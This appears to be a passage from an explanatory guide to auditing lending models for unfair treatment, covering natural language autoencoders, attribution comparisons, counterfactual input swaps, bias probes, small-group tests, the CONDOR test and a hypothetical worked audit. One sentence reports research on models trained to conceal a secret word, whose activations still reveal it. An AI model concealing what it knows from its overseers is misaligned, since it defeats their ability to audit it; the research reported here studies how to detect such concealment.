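A newer method, the natural language autoencoder, uses one model to describe an activation in words and a second to try to reconstruct the activation from that description. Bazzani and Mossing (2026) found in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* that these descriptions can contain information that a model fails to report. The small model Qwen3-8B was usually better at identifying a writer's native language or age group from descriptions of its own activations than from the writing itself. Such descriptions could help an auditor check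 whether a model has inferred something about an applicant from a résumé without a name.

However, the descriptions are not yet reliable. *From Correlation to Cause* (2026) notes that they contain false claims about the text at a rate that doesn't fall with training. Bazzani and Mossing reduced the problem with a short round of extra training that rewarded true claims. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) cites an experiment in which descriptions identified the right activation among 1,000 candidates 95.7% of the time. Simple linear classifiers were still better at identifying what the activations contained.

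A description might also just repeat the text. If the résumé has a name on it, a description that mentions race may add nothing. *Selecting The Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) provides some evidence against this objection. For models trained to hint at a secret word without ever saying it, the descriptions stated the word at 14% to 27% of positions in the text.

The most relevant test for a fairness audit is whether a description can show what caused a decision. Bazzani and Mossing gave Qwen3-8B multiple-choice questions with a misleading hint and selected the ones it got wrong. They then removed the hint and checked whether the descriptions could predict if the answer would change. Their improvements to the method helped with most other tasks but not this one. They also cite a 2026 study by Karvonen and colleagues in which several internal methods were no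 better than the transcript alone at predicting whether an edit to the prompt would change a model's behaviour. An auditor can find out the effect of one such edit, changing the name on a résumé, by running the model again.

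## How should an auditor use explanation comparisons alongside other tests?

A gap between two groups' explanations can tell an auditor where to look in a model, but the auditor still has to query or inspect the model to learn what it does there. A workable audit has six steps:

1. List the legitimate features before seeing any results. The verdict depends on this list, so an auditor who writes it afterwards can pick the verdict.
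2. Check the size of each group and the quality of the matches. Small groups and poor matches produce differences that have nothing to do with the model.
3. Compare approval rates and, where the records allow, error rates. These tests are cheap, and unequal outcomes matter even if the explanations are identical.
4. Compare attributions using at least two explanation methods and one shared reference input. If the methods disagree, the gap may come from the explainer.
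5. Shuffle the group labels and repeat the comparison, because chance alone produces some difference.
6. Change the inputs and query the model again. Do this even if the explanations match, since a lender can apply separate pass marks after computing the score.

The first step, deciding which features are legitimate, is easy to get wrong. In their credit paper, Popoola and Sheppard name employment length and liquid assets among the typical legitimate features for lending, but left both out when they matched people in the German Credit dataset. An auditor can sort every feature into accepted, rejected or disputed, then run the audit with and without the disputed ones.

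For the second step, Popoola and Sheppard's matching procedure can leave a person unmatched if nobody in the other group is similar enough. This is better than accepting a bad match, but the auditor should report how many people it excludes. If few people in group A have incomes as low as some in group B, the audit will not cover B's poorest applicants.

### The survey's six-step workflow

In their survey, Popoola and Sheppard recommend a different set of six steps. They consider the first four a minimum for any model in use and the last two advisable for high-stakes decisions.

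| Step | What the auditor does | Null score | Direct test of decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Computes outcome metrics | None specified | No |
| 2 | Compares attributions for matched pairs, and the quality or stability of explanations | Built into the procedural score, but not specified for the other measures | No |
| 3 | Switches the protected attribute and computes EDiff | None | No, because EDiff compares only explanations |
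| 4 | Compares how much each group would have to change to get a favourable decision | A significance test | Partly, but it doesn't test the effect of group |
| 5 | Repeats steps 2 to 4 on later data | As above | As above |
| 6 | Tests whether people from affected groups understand the explanations | Not applicable | No |

Step 3 comes close to a direct test. The auditor already has both versions of each application, so comparing the two decisions would take almost no extra work. The workflow instead treats any EDiff above zero as procedural unfairness. Software often estimates attributions, and estimation errors can push EDiff above zero even if the model ignores the protected attribute, so the auditor needs to know how large EDiff gets for such a model.

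Popoola and Sheppard also recommend EDiff for detecting proxies, but EDiff is zero whenever the model has no input for the protected attribute. Their workflow doesn't set the list of legitimate features or check group sizes, but it covers later data and people's understanding, which the procedure above leaves out.

### Changing an input and querying again

The simplest direct test is to submit an application twice, changing only the protected attribute. To test a suspected proxy, the auditor gives everyone the same value for that feature, such as the average.

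Barach's method replaces protected attributes and listed proxies with the privileged group's values. It takes two queries per decision, doesn't require access to the model's internals, and helps an auditor decide which decisions to review by hand. On the Adult dataset, using it to choose 5% of decisions for review found 55% of the people who were denied a favourable decision because of their protected attributes, compared with 6% when reviewers chose cases by group. However, the same replacement was also used to define who had been harmed.

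Replacing several attributes together can make the results hard to interpret. On Adult, Barach reports that protected attributes added an average of 7.5 points for the privileged group and subtracted 8 for the disadvantaged one. But giving someone a value they already have can't change their score, so the 7.5 points must come from other attributes he replaced at the same time, or from a baseline other than the one he describes. An auditor should replace attributes one at a time as well as all together.

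As Barach acknowledges, the method misses any proxy that isn't on the list.

### Bias probes

Ajarra and Basu (2026), in *Efficient Active Auditing of Multi-Group Fairness with Bias Probes*, propose a test that shows where outcomes differ without revealing every decision. The auditor submits one person from each group, and the lender returns only the difference between the two decisions. With two groups, A and B, the difference is +1 if the lender approves only the person from A, −1 if it approves only the person from B, and 0 if it makes the same decision for both. The average over many random pairs equals the gap in approval rates, regardless of how the auditor pairs people.

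The auditor can then see how the average varies with a feature such as income:

$$e(z_A, z_B) = E\bigl[h(X_A) - h(X_B) \mid \text{incomes } z_A \text{ and } z_B\bigr],$$

where $h$ is 1 for an approval and 0 for a refusal.

This would expose the earlier lender that approves A on income and B on job tenure. The overall average is zero, but it differs by income. Among people with high incomes, the lender approves everyone in A and 35 of 50 in B, so the average is +0.30. Among people with low incomes, it approves nobody in A and 15 of 50 in B, so the average is −0.30.

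A lender that applies one formula to everyone can also produce such a pattern, because two people with the same income may differ in debt or tenure. Ajarra and Basu therefore warn against reading the results as causal effects or as ordinary feature importance. In their tests, gaps on COMPAS varied with the number of prior arrests, and gaps between the sexes in a student dataset varied with past class failures. An auditor could use these results to choose which inputs to change in a direct test.

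An answer of +1 reveals both decisions, so the probes conceal them only when the answer is 0.

Ajarra and Basu also designed a version for lenders that falsify some of their answers. It queries many similar pairs and takes the most common answer. On COMPAS with a linear model, a 40% chance of attack on each answer raised the error in the estimated gap only from 0.019 to 0.021. Their guarantee holds only if this chance stays below one half for every query, so it would not cover a lender that always lied about one district.

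### Testing small groups

An auditor who divides applicants by race, sex and age soon has groups too small for a fixed threshold to be useful. Ferrara's thesis includes a test that adapts to group size, first published as *Size-adaptive Hypothesis Testing for Fairness* (2025). The auditor counts approvals and refusals in the group and among everyone else. If all four counts are at least 30, a standard large-sample test gives a confidence interval for the gap in approval rates. Otherwise, a Bayesian calculation uses the counts to simulate many plausible pairs of approval rates, and the gap counts as a violation if the middle 95% of the simulated differences excludes zero.

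The calculation also shows when a group is too small to test. If the lender refuses 30% of applicants overall, it must refuse at least 6 people in a group of 10 for the result to count as evidence of disadvantage. If it refuses 50% overall, it must refuse at least 9. If it refuses 90% overall, the group must have at least 35 people, even if the lender refuses all of them. A smaller group can't fail the test for disadvantage, so passing it isn't evidence of fairness.

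In one small COMPAS subgroup, a fixed threshold of 10 percentage points found a violation in about half of 20 random data splits, while the new test gave the same result every time. In large groups, a gap can be statistically significant but too small to matter. The auditor should report the interval as well as the test result.

### Dependence on group after relevant features

Sometimes the auditor has only a list of applicants in the order the lender ranked them, and can't query the model. Ferrara's thesis offers a test for this case called CONDOR. It tests whether

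$$D \perp G \mid R,$$

meaning that the ranking $D$ is independent of group $G$ among people with the same relevant features $R$.

CONDOR measures how similar each pair of people is in rank and in protected attributes, then removes the part of each similarity that the relevant features can predict. If the remaining parts are still related, the ranking may depend on group in a way the relevant features don't explain. To get a null score, CONDOR estimates each person's chance of belonging to each group from their relevant features, then uses these chances to assign groups at random 1,000 times. This preserves the link between group and relevant features such as income, which ordinary shuffling would break.

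Ferrara and his co-authors combine this with a test of whether the ranking is related to group at all:

| | Ranking related to group overall | Not related overall |
|---|---|---|
| Still related after accounting for relevant features | Direct influence | "Causally impossible" |
| No longer related | Indirect influence through relevant features | No influence |

The "impossible" case can happen, as in the example of the lender with two rules. The proof assumes that if two things are statistically unrelated, no causal path connects them. This assumption fails when effects cancel out, which is what many explanation audits are meant to find. An auditor who gets the "impossible" result should investigate it.

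"Direct influence" also needs careful interpretation, because the proof assumes that the ranking uses only the listed features and the protected attributes. If the lender also considers savings and the auditor has no record of them, a difference in savings between groups could look like direct discrimination.

In tests on real data, CONDOR correctly found no influence when random noise replaced the protected attribute, while two of the three competing methods falsely detected one. CONDOR also found a direct influence of race in the Adult dataset. But the "ranking" was the income recorded in the dataset, so the result shows that race was related to income even after accounting for the other features, not that a model had used race.

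### What access each test requires

| Test | Access to the model | Records |
|---|---|---|
| Outcome metrics, including the size-adaptive test | None | Decisions and groups, plus true results for error rates |
| Attribution comparisons | Many queries, and the model's slopes for integrated gradients | Features and groups |
| Changing an attribute or proxy | Two queries per decision | Features and a replacement value |
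| Bias probes | Differences between decisions for people from different groups | A pool of people sorted by group |
| CONDOR | None | Relevant features, groups and the ranking |

Only the replacement test can work without records of people's protected attributes, but the auditor still needs those records to see which group the replacement helps. Ferrara notes that European data-protection rules restrict the use of such records, which makes audits harder. An auditor might estimate race from names and addresses, but the estimates would depend partly on neighbourhood, one of the features under suspicion.

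### An illustrative audit

In this hypothetical audit, the lender uses its original four-feature formula, but the auditor sees only the scores and decisions. Each group has 1,000 applicants, with the averages shown in the earlier loan table. The auditor accepts income, debt and job years as legitimate, and lists the neighbourhood default rate as disputed.

The lender approves 540 applicants from A and 460 from B. The gap is 8 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval of about 4 to 12, so chance is an unlikely explanation. The auditor can't compare error rates, because nobody knows whether the refused applicants would have repaid.

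Next, the auditor computes Shapley values and trains a classifier to predict people's group from them, as in the Equal Treatment Inspector. On the other half of the applicants, the classifier has an AUC of 0.68. When the group labels are shuffled, the AUC averages 0.50 and falls between 0.46 and 0.54 in 95% of shuffles. The attributions therefore carry information about group, which means that the lender uses at least one feature whose values differ between A and B. The lender could produce this result with one formula for both groups or a separate formula for each. Integrated gradients would give the same attributions for a linear formula, so the auditor uses DiCE as the second method. It shows that refused applicants from B are more likely than those from A to need a different neighbourhood to get approved.

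The auditor then pairs applicants from A and B who have similar incomes and debts, which leaves 600 pairs. A new classifier trained and tested on these pairs has an AUC of 0.52. Swapping the labels within pairs gives AUCs between 0.48 and 0.52, so the result is at the edge of what chance would produce. Most of the group information in the attributions has disappeared after matching.

It would be wrong to conclude that income and debt caused the whole difference. In this example, people with similar finances tend to live in similar areas, so matching on income and debt also removed most of the difference in neighbourhoods. The figure doesn't rule out a serious problem for a few people either. If 24 of the 600 people from B had attributions unlike anyone's in A, and the other 576 were indistinguishable from A, the AUC would be

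$$0.04 \times 1 + 0.96 \times 0.5 = 0.52.$$

The auditor therefore queries the model again, first switching the recorded group in all 2,000 files. No decisions change, which rules out separate formulas or pass marks based on that record for these applicants. Next, the auditor gives everyone the average neighbourhood default rate of 8%, which changes the approvals to 470 in A and 530 in B. The neighbourhood rate accounts for more than the whole gap. Once it is equal for everyone, B does better because its advantages in debt and job tenure slightly outweigh its lower incomes.

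Among the matched pairs with the least similar explanations, the auditor finds 24 people from B who live in one district with a 20% default rate. That rate lowers each of their scores by 18 points, and the lender refuses 22 of them. With the average rate, the lender would refuse only 9.

The auditor can report that the model denies some applicants loans because of the neighbourhood feature, and that most of these applicants are in group B. To judge whether the lender has a good reason to use the feature, the auditor could ask for a version of the model trained without it. If that version predicts repayment almost as well, the lender will find it hard to justify using the feature.

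### What to do after each finding

| Finding | What it shows | What it does not show | Next test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approval rates differ by more than chance | Outcomes are unequal | Which features are responsible, or whether their use is justified | Split the gap by feature, then replace the disputed ones |
| A group is too small to test | The data can't settle the question | That the group is treated fairly | Collect more decisions |
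| Attributions predict group better than shuffled labels do | The model uses something related to group | That it has separate rules | Match people on legitimate features |
| The AUC falls to its null score after matching | The difference went along with the matched features | That those features caused it, or that nobody is treated differently | Replace disputed features and check the least similar pairs |
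| The AUC stays high after close matching | Group, or a feature left out of the matching, affects the scores | That the cause is improper | Change group and each unmatched feature separately |
| Explanation methods disagree | The result depends on the method | Which method is right about fairness | Use the same reference input, then query the model |
| One group's explanations are less stable | Small changes in the inputs alter them more | That the model uses different criteria | Add noise to the inputs and count changed decisions |
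| Switching only the group changes decisions | The model uses group directly | How many people are affected, if the auditor tried only a few files | Repeat on a random sample |
| Switching only the group changes nothing | No direct use of group in the cases tested | That proxies have no effect | Replace suspected proxies |
| The ranking depends on group after accounting for relevant features | The listed features don't explain the whole relationship | That the lender used group, since a feature may be missing | Obtain the missing features or query the model |
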